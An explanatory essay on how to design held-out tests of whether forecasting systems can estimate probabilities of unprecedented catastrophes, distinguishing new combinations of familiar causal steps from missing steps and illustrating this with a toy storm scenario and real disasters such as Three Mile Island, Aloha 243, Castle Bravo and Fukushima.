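# Compositional novelty and genuinely new mechanisms in held-out catastrophe tests

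## What a held-out catastrophe test is, and the two ways its catastrophe can be new

A held-out catastrophe test measures how well a forecasting system estimates the probability of a disaster absent from its training data. The tester builds a simulated environment and calculates the probability of a certain catastrophe there. The tester then removes every example of one route to that catastrophe from the training data and asks the system for the probability. Such tests could be useful for Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Scientist AI could estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and reject the action if that probability is too high.

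The catastrophe can be new to the system in two main ways. The data may include all of its causes but not in that sequence, or one of the causes may be missing from the data. The two cases require different abilities, so a system that handles one may fail at the other.

### Why records cannot check these probabilities

Forecasters usually show that their probabilities are sound by making many forecasts and comparing them with what happened. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17 per cent. The figure is useful because the same person has put 17 per cent on hundreds of other events, and roughly 17 per cent of those happened. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. An unprecedented catastrophe has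 no such set of comparable forecasts.

Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20,000. The probability of a century without the catastrophe is about 95 per cent if the first expert is right and 99.5 per cent if the second is, so such a century would be only weak evidence about which estimate is better.

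A good record on ordinary questions may not make up for the lack of one on catastrophes. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute analysed a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters, when 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Participants' accuracy on those 38 had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not close the gap between the specialists and the less pessimistic superforecasters, because neither group's views changed materially. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, goes further and argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for past frequencies to yield odds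 at all.

Analysts who want to put a probability on an unprecedented event have to calculate it from a model. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. One method they describe treats an unprecedented event as the last in a chain of events that each have precedents, and multiplies the conditional probabilities along the chain. This method requires a good deal of judgement. Two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza sets off a pandemic differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection coincides with a failure of biosecurity. Neither estimate could be checked against past cases, because no such pandemic was on record.

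*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses an example to show a further weakness of very small calculated probabilities. A report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

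### A world with known probabilities

A synthetic world is a simulated environment whose designer knows its causal rules and true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses such worlds because a real case has only one outcome. Whether or not a company defaults on its debts, the result doesn't show whether its chance of default was 10 per cent or 40. In the simulated worlds, Dai and colleagues specify how every case comes about, write a short memo about each case that omits some of the causes, and calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who bring in 80.7 per cent of its revenue. Given this memo, the probability of default within a year is 0.123. The systems under test receive example memos with their outcomes but never the probabilities,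 and Dai and colleagues compare each answer with the exact figure.

Researchers in neighbouring fields use similar methods. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) randomly generates causal worlds, along with data, questions and correct answers, so that conclusions do not depend on a few hand-made examples. Climate scientists have long used a simulation as a "pseudo-reality". *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) does this for the storm that struck California's Oroville Dam in 2017. It treats a physics-based simulation of the storm in a warmer or cooler climate as the truth and scores AI weather models by how close they come to it.

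A designer can write the rules of a synthetic world as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that has causes in the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The level of gas depends on whether someone has connected the supply and on the position of the knob. The flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. If an equation includes a random draw, the causes determine only the probability of the effect. Each equation works independently of the others. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it overrides the equation for the flame, but the meat still cooks according to its own equation. This independence lets the designer build one place where a rule operates and another where it has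 nothing to act on.

A *causal step* is one rule by which a state of some variables changes the probability of another state, over a stated range of conditions. A *chain* is a sequence of causal steps that leads from an ordinary event to a catastrophe. The *estimator* is the system being tested, and it learns from *training data*, which are examples from the synthetic world. The *support* of the training data is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur in them. A *holdout* is the material the designer keeps out of the training data and uses for the test. *Ground truth* is the true probability of the catastrophe, which the designer calculates from the rules of the world and withholds from the estimator.

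What counts as one step depends on the *grain*, meaning how finely the designer divides the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether one variable directly causes another depends on which variables the model includes.

### The storm and the water supply

A synthetic world might consist of small towns. In one of them, the test town, a storm can lead to a poisoned water supply. The storm cuts the power with probability 0.05. A power cut stops the cooling at a chemical store with probability 0.1. Lost cooling ruptures a tank with probability 0.2, and a rupture poisons the water supply with probability 0.5. Each of these probabilities depends only on the event just before it, and in the test town the events have no other causes. The estimator has to estimate the probability of a poisoned water supply given a storm. The ground truth is the product of the four probabilities,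 0.0005, or one storm in 2,000.

In version one of the test, the training data show every step, each in a different town. Storms cut the power in town A, which has no chemical store. In town B, damaged cables cause power cuts, some of which stop the cooling at a store whose tanks are empty. Town C has full tanks that sometimes rupture after the cooling breaks down, but they are far from any water supply. In town D, vehicles run into tanks beside the reservoir, and half of the resulting ruptures poison the water. No town has the whole chain, and no storm in the training data leads to poisoned water.

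Here the estimator has all the numbers it needs. It has to treat the power cut that ends the first step as the same kind of event as the power cut that begins the second, and match events in the same way where the later steps connect. It also has to assume that a rule from one town holds in another, and then combine the four probabilities. A *compositional holdout* is a test of this kind, in which the hidden chain contains only steps that appeared separately in the training data.

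Version two removes town C from the training data. Now no training town has a tank that ruptures from loss of cooling, and the only ruptures left are caused by vehicles in town D. The test town, the question and the ground truth stay the same.

Combining familiar steps no longer gives the answer, because the 0.2 appears nowhere in the data. An estimator that relies only on steps it has seen has no route from the storm to the tank, so it puts the probability at or near zero. It can do better by using information from outside the training data, such as the fact that some chemicals build up pressure as they warm. Without such information, it can still set aside some probability, called a *reserve probability*, for causes it has no model of. This serves the same purpose as the allowance for a flawed argument in the example from Ord and colleagues. A reserve keeps the estimate above zero, but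 the training data gives no basis for choosing its size. A test like version two is an *unseen-step holdout*, because its hidden chain needs at least one step absent from the training data.

Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction for language tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) requires that a compositional test use only elements and combination rules that occur in training, but in combinations that do not. A model might train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then be tested on "jump twice and turn left". The same condition can be applied to chains of causes. Let *K* be the set of causal steps in the training data and *H* the set of steps that the hidden chain needs. In a compositional holdout, *H* ⊆ *K*, but the full chain never occurs in training. In an unseen-step holdout, at least one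 member of *H* is outside *K*. In the storm example, *H* has four members, and *K* contains all four in version one and three in version two.

Compositional holdouts can be more or less strict. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, built Sudoku-like puzzles from a pool of 49 extra rules and distinguished two cases. In the milder case, the full set of rules in a test puzzle is new, but any two of those rules may have appeared together during training. In the stricter case, the puzzle contains a *new pairing*, meaning two familiar rules that never appeared together in any training example. Version one of the storm test is strict in this sense because each town has only one step, so every two consecutive steps in the chain form a new pairing. A milder version would include a town where storms cut the power and the power cuts then stop the cooling,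 along with similar towns for the other pairs of consecutive steps, and would hold out only the full sequence of four.

### A familiar step beyond its observed range

Some catastrophes fit neither version. Suppose town C is back in the data, but its cooling never fails for more than two hours at a time, so ruptures there are very rare. In the test town the cooling fails for twelve hours, and the probability of 0.2 applies to a failure of that length. The step is familiar because the training data include tanks that ruptured after losing cooling. But those data cover only short failures, so the estimator has to estimate how the probability of rupture grows with time. This is an *out-of-range step*, meaning a familiar step acting at a strength or in conditions beyond those in the training data.

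| Causal step | True probability in the test town | Version one | Version two | Out-of-range case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm cuts power | 0.05 | Seen in town A | Seen in town A | Seen in town A |
| Power cut stops cooling | 0.1 | Seen in town B | Seen in town B | Seen in town B |
| Lost cooling ruptures a tank | 0.2 | Seen in town C | Never seen | Seen in town C, for short failures only |
| Rupture poisons the water supply | 0.5 | Seen in town D | Seen in town D | Seen in town D |

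Something similar happened at Crosby, Texas, in 2017. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences* describes a plant that stored organic peroxides, compounds that decompose and catch fire unless kept cold. Flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the plant's power and disabled the backup generators, the liquid nitrogen system and some of the refrigerated trailers. Over the following days more than 350,000 pounds of peroxides burned, part of them in a controlled burn. The site had flooded before, but employees could recall no flood deeper than two feet, and Harvey brought at least four. People with decades of experience at the plant had expected light flooding that would not affect the safety systems.

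Weather researchers have run holdout tests of this kind on real data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI model can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones absent from its training data. They trained versions of the FourCastNet model on records from 1979 to 2015. For some versions, they first removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the records, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms.

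Later work gives some grounds for optimism about extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of probabilistic AI forecasts, disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a rainfall generator. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced many storms in the excluded range. But an estimator has to determine how probable such storms are, which is harder than producing them.

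People use the phrase "never happened before" for a new sequence of familiar steps, a step that nobody has seen, and a familiar step at a new strength. It is also often unclear whose record the phrase refers to. In 2024 Dubai had rainfall roughly twice the highest value for its region in the training data of two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the models still forecast it up to eight days ahead. They could probably do so because the data included similar events in other parts of the world. The rainfall was therefore much less new to the models than to Dubai. Similarly, in version one of the storm example, a rupture after lost cooling is new to the test town but familiar from town C. In version two, it is new to every town in the data.

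## Real disasters made of familiar steps and real disasters that needed an unknown one

The designer of a held-out catastrophe test has to decide what kind of disaster the test should represent before choosing which causal steps to hide. Two existing ways of classifying real disasters can help with this choice. Risk analysts separate rare combinations of known events from events beyond basic knowledge. Sociologists separate accidents in which small faults combine from accidents in which engineers relied on a reasonable but false belief. The two distinctions overlap, but people who use them still disagree about some well-known cases.

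### Perfect storms and black swans

In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012) uses the two phrases for different kinds of uncertainty. According to a summary in Claims Journal (2012), a perfect storm is uncertain mainly because several rare but known events have to coincide, while a black swan is uncertain because people do not properly understand the phenomenon or, in the extreme case, do not know that it exists. Companies and officials often use these phrases after a disaster to suggest that nobody could have planned for it, and Paté-Cornell objects to this excuse.

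Risk analysts call these two kinds of uncertainty aleatory and epistemic. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains them with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6, and the only uncertainty is aleatory, about the result of the throw. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and this uncertainty is epistemic. A single probability can combine both kinds. Suppose there is an even chance that the die is balanced or that it is loaded to show a six half the time. The probability of a six is then 1/3, but a reader given only that figure can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the throw and how much from ignorance about the die.

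In Paté-Cornell's view, analysts can estimate the probability of a perfect storm before it happens by multiplying conditional probabilities. To do this, they need to know how much one event raises the chance of another. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If floods cause most failures, so the second pump fails half the time that the first does, the chance is 1 in 200.

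*How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford article about her research, adds that people have already observed both the events in a perfect storm and the dependences among them. The estimator has less information in version one of the storm test. Its data never show whether a tank ruptures more often when a storm caused the power cut than when a damaged cable did, so the estimator has to assume that the cause makes no difference.

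Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare, and the article gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. A new influenza virus does not qualify, because health officials can watch for warning signs of its arrival. She thinks that nobody can assess the risk of an event like AIDS in advance, and that the best defence is to watch for signals and respond quickly.

Her claim that black swans are rare is a judgement rather than a count, and it depends on a generous standard for what people know. She treats an event as foreseeable if the relevant evidence existed somewhere, even if the people in charge ignored it. She also lets analysts borrow evidence from similar systems. For example, the first nuclear power plants had some novel parts, but US Navy submarine reactors had already provided experience with similar ones. Under a stricter standard that counted only what a particular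 plant's operators had seen, many more disasters would be black swans.

### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out his theory of normal accidents in a 1984 book. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, summarises the theory and adds a category. Perrow notes that every large technical system has minor faults, such as stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured warning lights. Engineers tolerate these faults because each is harmless on its own and several are very unlikely to combine to cause a disaster. But in a system with millions of interacting parts, faults can combine in an enormous number of ways.

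Suppose a plant has a billion possible combinations of faults that would each cause a disaster, and each combination has a one in a billion chance of occurring during the plant's life. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 63 per cent. Engineers can therefore expect an accident without knowing which one it will be, and after it happens they have little reason to expect the same one again. Perrow used the word "normal" to mean inevitable in certain systems, and he did not think such accidents were common. He did not count the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents.

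A system is prone to normal accidents when it is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts interact in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that people have little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in sociology does not immediately spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants and large aircraft among the systems that are both.

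Perrow says that nobody can predict a normal accident, while Paté-Cornell says that analysts should anticipate conjunctions of known events. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because they are concerned with predicting different things. Perrow is concerned with the exact sequence of faults. Paté-Cornell wants the probability of a failure, not a forecast of how it will unfold, and she groups scenarios into classes because a list of every detailed scenario would be unmanageable. An estimator in a held-out test has a task like hers.

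Downer argues that another group of accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents, is also unavoidable. They happen because an engineering assumption proves false, although engineers had sound reasons for it at the time. No test can reproduce every real-world condition, so engineers have to decide which ones matter and leave out the rest. They decide partly by using the theory they are testing, so if the theory omits something important, the test may omit it too. Downer's later article, *737-Cabriolet* (2011), bases the idea on a constructivist view of knowledge, which denies that engineers have direct access to objective facts about a technology. A reader can reject that philosophy and still accept that a well-tested belief may be false.

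| Point of comparison | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody predicts it | Minor faults can interact in too many ways | Engineers rely on a reasonable belief that is false |
| Which systems are prone to it | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Whether it recurs | The same combination is unlikely to recur | It is likely to recur until engineers correct the belief |
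| Whether it overturns engineering knowledge | Rarely | Yes |

An epistemic accident tends to recur because many machines have usually been built on the same false belief. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the first four months of 1954. Investigators could not establish the cause of the first crash because the wreckage lay under the sea. The authorities stopped the flights only after the second crash, and then found that stress concentrated at the corners of the square windows had started cracks.

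The two theories also differ on new technology. Perrow lists exotic new materials among the reasons modern aircraft are safe. Downer regards a new material as a source of risk even when the part is simple, because engineers have decades of experience with aluminium and cannot assume that its lessons apply to a composite. On his account, a test designer who wants a realistic unseen-step holdout should draw examples from young technologies.

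### Three Mile Island: minor faults that combined

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is Perrow's main example. The second reactor was running at 97 per cent power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators began to stop, 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the steam turbine and the electric generator, as it should have. The rest of the sequence, mostly as Downer tells it, went as follows:

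1. Moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves and cut off the flow of cold water to the cooling system.
2. Backup valves should have restored the flow, but someone had left them closed.
3. An indicator light in the control room showed that they were closed, but a tag hanging from a switch above hid the light.
4. The water in the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping.
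5. Another indicator light misled the operators about the position of the relief valve. They did not understand the state of the reactor in time to prevent part of the core from melting.

Downer's account says the relief valve failed to open, but it opened as designed and then stuck open. This correction does not change the classification. Engineers already knew that valves stick, that warning lights can be misleading and that a reactor overheats if it loses water. The accident gave them no reason to revise their understanding of valves or warning lights, and the plant could run for thousands of years before the same faults occurred together again.

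The danger may still have been foreseeable. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by the US government's audit office (GAO), reviewed eight investigative reports. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, poor design, inadequate operator training and inadequate procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The review supports Perrow's description of the accident as a combination. It also suggests that an analyst with the regulator's files could have given a higher probability to an accident of this general kind, even without foreseeing the tag that covered the light.

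### Aloha 243: a mistaken belief about cracks

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into small panels. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, opening a small flap of skin that would release the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, the engineers' estimate of the worst damage a broken engine blade could do.

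*Boeing 737-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how the fuselage failed on Flight 243. On early 737s, an adhesive joined overlapping sheets of skin and was supposed to carry the load from the cabin pressure. Where the adhesive did not hold, moisture entered the gap, corroded the metal and separated the sheets further. The rivets then carried the load, and the shape of their holes concentrated the stress. Small cracks formed around many neighbouring rivets, and these could join suddenly into one long crack. On Flight 243 the cracks joined past the 40-inch limit, and the tear straps did not contain them.

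Downer explains that engineers knew small cracks could form around rivets, but believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. Boeing had good evidence for its design. Its engineers had driven two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin had flapped open as they expected. They had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as the aircraft was intended to fly, without producing major cracks.

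The aircraft in the accident had completed 89,680 flight cycles, well within the range covered by Boeing's fatigue test. But it was 19 years old, had flown in warm, salty air, and had joints that had not bonded properly, whereas Boeing had tested a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory. The range of a causal step therefore has several dimensions, and a test can cover one of them well while barely covering the others.

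In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the separated joints and the fatigue damage. There had been many warnings. The FAA account lists reports of corroded joints from 1970 and of unstuck tear straps from 1974. In 1981 another 737 broke up in flight over Taiwan because its lower fuselage was extensively corroded. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks at four of the joints, and Boeing advised them to inspect more. The FAA made inspection compulsory at only two, and the joint that failed on Flight 243 was not one of them.

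This history makes Aloha a weaker example of an unforeseeable accident than Downer suggests. It does not refute his argument, because the FAA also says that people did not fully understand what the corrosion and cracking implied. Several tests and years of service had seemed to confirm that the tear straps would work. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA record, likewise notes that the original design did not account for this pattern of cracking. Most of the steps in the accident were familiar, and the mistaken belief concerned the last one. Downer expects some readers to classify Aloha differently and offers it as an illustration, not as proof that epistemic accidents exist.

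### Castle Bravo: a missing reaction

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, is a clearer example of a missing causal step. The lithium in the bomb's fuel was 40 per cent the isotope lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left the relevant reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of five megatons (five million tons of TNT), and the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as five to six megatons.

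The sources describe the missing reaction differently. In *The Black Hole Case*, a neutron strikes a lithium-7 nucleus and two neutrons come out, leaving lithium-6 as extra fuel. In The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, neutrons turn lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. The tritium reaction is the usual explanation. In either version, material that the model had treated as inert added greatly to the explosion.

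The error also recurred, as Downer's account of epistemic accidents suggests it would. Castle Romeo, a later test in the same series, yielded 11 megatons, about three times the prediction. *The Black Hole Case* attributes the underestimate to the same false assumptions.

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that the designers had also calculated a maximum possible yield at the request of the scientists running the test. The designers did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it, and the actual yield of 15 megatons fell within the limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. An upper limit can protect people from an effect that nobody has modelled. Its purpose is similar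 to that of a reserve probability, although it does not give the likelihood of the effect.

The harm to people on nearby islands depended on another mistake. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 residents to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would still have been very large. They attribute the contamination mainly to radioactive debris falling from the stratosphere much sooner than expected. Ivy Mike, a hydrogen bomb test in 1952, had left puzzlingly little fallout, and planners had concluded that they could conduct the new tests without evacuating the nearby atolls. The missing lithium reaction explains the size of the explosion but not, by itself, the disaster on the islands. A test designer who wanted to imitate Castle Bravo would first have to choose which of these two outcomes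 to reproduce.

The same scientists could imagine catastrophes made of familiar steps. Before Ivy Mike, they considered whether the explosion might set off an underwater landslide at the edge of the atoll, which might then cause a tsunami. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion do this, but underwater landslides had occurred at Bikini and other atolls. Oceanographers used the size of those slides to assess the danger and said they could not rule out a destructive wave. Experts met and judged the risk too small to justify major changes to the test, and no such wave occurred.

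### Fukushima: a wave beyond the design but within the historical record

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant began with a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high. Claims Journal reports that the designers had planned for waves of no more than 5.7 metres, based on the wave that reached the area after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. But the historical record also included a tsunami in 869 that travelled four kilometres inland and one in 1611 with an estimated maximum height of about 20 metres.

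The wave was therefore an out-of-range step for the plant's design, much like the floodwater at the chemical plant in Crosby, but it was within the known range for that part of Japan. Tsunami height varies along a coast, so the wave that reached 20 metres in 1611 may not have reached that height at the plant's site. It still shows that 5.7 metres was a poor upper limit for the area.

Some commentators called Fukushima a perfect storm of compounding mishaps. Paté-Cornell rejects that description, according to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses*, and blames a failure to assess basic probabilities from experience. Counting mishaps can mislead because, as her wider work explains, an external event such as a flood can affect all the parts of a system at once. A large enough wave makes several failures likely together, so an analyst who multiplied their separate probabilities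 would make the accident look far less likely than it was.

### The DC-10 cargo door and the limits of labels

Perrow and Downer classify the DC-10 airliner's cargo door failures differently. A flawed door latch led to more than one accident, and Perrow cites these as examples of normal accidents. Downer argues that they are component failure accidents by Perrow's own definitions, because the latch was a single point of failure. In a component failure accident, one failure causes others through predictable connections. Downer also classifies the door failures as epistemic accidents. He considers the two labels compatible because a single part can fail for a reason that engineers had no cause to suspect.

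The accidents recurred, which favours Downer's reading over Perrow's, because a chance alignment of many minor faults should almost never happen twice. But recurrence does not show that the engineers' original belief was reasonable, since a part can also fail repeatedly because people knew about the defect and did not fix it. Perrow holds that component failure accidents are avoidable if engineers and their organisations are careful enough, and Downer denies that this is always true. Their dispute is therefore partly about blame, which a test designer does not have to settle.

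### Questions that sort a disaster

A designer can learn more by asking whether each causal step was familiar, but first has to choose which outcome to explain and which record counts as prior knowledge, with a cut-off date before the disaster. The choice of outcome matters because the yield of Castle Bravo and the fallout on the islands had different explanations. For Fukushima, the record might be the plant's design documents or the whole history of tsunamis in the region. Without a cut-off date, knowledge gained from the investigation can make an unknown step look familiar.

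The designer can then ask whether someone had documented each step before the disaster. A missing step, such as the lithium-7 reaction in the yield model, puts the disaster in the same group as an unseen-step holdout. Someone must have documented how one event leads to the next, as well as the events themselves. Engineers knew about small cracks and large ruptures, but did not expect the cracks to turn into the rupture so quickly.

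When every step of a disaster is on record, the type of held-out test it resembles depends on whether the steps had occurred together before. The full sequence at Three Mile Island had not occurred before, so the accident resembles a compositional holdout. If some of the steps had already occurred together, the closest match is the milder form of that test. If the whole sequence had occurred before, the disaster was a rare repetition.

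Finally, the designer has to check whether any step acted outside its known range, considering every condition that could affect the step, including age, climate and quality of manufacture as well as strength. A disaster can involve both an out-of-range step and a new combination, so the answers below do not always lead to a single category.

| Disaster | Was each step documented? | Had the steps met before? | Was any step outside its known range? |
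|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes, as general types of fault | Not in the full sequence | No |
| Aloha 243 | All except the sudden joining of cracks past the tear straps | Poor bonding, corrosion and cracking had | Yes, in age, climate and quality of bonding |
| Castle Bravo, yield only | No, the model left out the lithium-7 reaction | No, because one step was missing | Yes, the fuel was of a new kind |
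| Fukushima | Yes | Earthquakes and large tsunamis had, in the same region | Yes for the plant's design, no for the regional record |

The entry for Aloha is the least certain because it depends on how finely causal steps are divided. If the joining of cracks counts as a separate step, the accident needed a step that engineers did not know. If it counts only as a fast form of crack growth, the accident involved a familiar step in unfamiliar conditions.

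## Deciding what counts as one causal step

Aloha 243 was hard to classify because its classification depended on where one causal step ended and the next began. Held-out tests have the same problem, because a designer who hides one step has already decided how to divide the process into steps, and another designer could divide it differently.

A critic could use this freedom to reject the distinction between the two kinds of test. At the level of basic physics, no disaster needs a new step, because every disaster recombines known laws. Even the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo obeyed ordinary nuclear physics. But at a coarse enough level, every unprecedented disaster is a single new step from an ordinary event to a catastrophe. If both descriptions are correct, the label on a test seems to depend on the designer's taste.

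### The Aloha cracks at two grains

At a coarse grain, roughly the one Downer uses to describe the accident, one step covers the whole failure of the joint, from a row of tiny cracks to a single long one. This step was new to engineers, who expected any rupture to open a visible flap of skin. According to the FAA, this belief shaped a special inspection programme for older 737s, due to start by November 1985. The programme left out the thin fuselage skin because its planners expected any serious damage there to be obvious.

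At a finer grain, the joining of cracks looks like ordinary mechanics. Brock, Jeong and Thomson pulled aluminium panels apart to find out when neighbouring cracks join. The metal just ahead of a crack's tip is under so much stress that it deforms permanently, and engineers call this region the plastic zone. Brock and colleagues used a rule proposed by T. Swift, that two cracks join when their plastic zones touch. Without corrections for the panel's width and for the effect of one crack on another, the rule gives:

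joining stress = *Y* × √(8*L* / (π²(*a* + *b*)))

Here *Y* is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, *L* is the gap between the cracks, and *a* and *b* are the half-lengths of the two cracks. One panel had a main crack 7.2 inches long, with a half-inch crack 0.65 inches beyond each end. The formula gives a joining stress of about 18,500 pounds per square inch, and the cracks actually joined at 17,300.

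The formula also helps to explain why the cracks join suddenly. Absorbing a small crack lengthens the main one, so the next gap of the same width breaks at a lower stress. In one panel, three gaps broke at the same stress. At this level of detail, the sudden failure is one simple step repeated.

But even under the finer description, the accident is not just a recombination of known steps. The formula for the size of a plastic zone dates from 1960, but the paper Brock and colleagues cite for Swift's rule dates from 1992, four years after the accident. They add that engineers had still not agreed on a rule for when cracks join.

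Knowing the fine steps also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the coarse one. On flat panels, the predicted joining stresses were 4.7 per cent too high on average, but individual predictions ranged from 16 per cent too low to 30 per cent too high. On curved panels with tear straps, which are closer to a real fuselage, the method overestimated the stress at final failure by as much as 77 per cent.

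### Fixing the grain by the estimator's evidence

A designer can answer the critic with a rule based on the estimator's training data. A step counts as seen only if the data determine how likely each possible result is once the cause has occurred, over the range in which the hidden chain uses that step.

Because the designer controls the synthetic world, they can apply the rule directly by changing the probability of a step and checking whether unlimited training data would look any different. In version two of the storm test, the chance that lost cooling ruptures a tank could rise from 0.2 to 0.9 without affecting the training data, because no training town contains that step. In version one, the same change would make tanks in town C rupture more often.

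This check gives the same answer if the designer treats everything from the storm to the poisoned water as one step. In version one, the data still fix that step's probability at 0.0005, because changing it would require changing a probability that is visible in one of the four towns. In version two, the designer can change it without changing any probability visible in those towns. However the designer divides the chain, the first test remains compositional and the second still needs something that the data do not contain.

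A known law helps only an estimator that has the law and can calculate with it, which is the reply to the argument from physics. The records of the four towns contain no atomic physics. The Aloha accident also becomes easier to classify. Boeing's blade tests showed how the skin behaved around one large tear, but the accident depended on how it behaved around a row of small cracks. The evidence did not determine the chance of a long rupture in those conditions, whether or not the joining of cracks counts as a separate step.

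A similar rule already exists for language tests. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) call a training set fair if a simple baseline model can learn the task perfectly from it. The baseline is given the way the parts of a problem fit together and memorises each part's output for each input, so it succeeds if the training data include every part with all its possible inputs.

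Their example uses eight short logical sentences built from "if–then", "not" and an operator that changes nothing. Four sentences are enough for training if they show "if–then" with all four pairs of truth values and each of the other operators with both values. The baseline can then work out the remaining four, because the result of "if–then" depends only on whether its parts are true, not on how they came to be true or false. Similarly, the tank in the storm test responds to lost cooling, whatever caused the loss.

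Geiger and colleagues want fair training sets so that they can interpret failures. If the data don't fully determine the answer, even a model that reasons well may get it wrong. A poor estimate in version two is therefore weak evidence that the estimator reasons badly.

### Where the rule leaves a judgement

The rule is clear when the data contain no examples of a step, and when they contain many examples under the conditions the hidden chain requires. An out-of-range step, such as the twelve-hour cooling failure, clearly does not count as seen.

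The amount of data needed is less clear. One example of each input is enough for a logical operator, which always gives the same output for the same input, but estimating a probability takes many examples. If tanks rupture in two of ten cooling failures, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.06 to 0.51. If the other three probabilities are known exactly, the estimate for the whole chain could range from one storm in 7,000 to one in 800. If tanks rupture in 200 of 1,000 failures, the interval narrows to between 0.18 and 0.23. The designer has to choose an acceptable margin of error before running the test.

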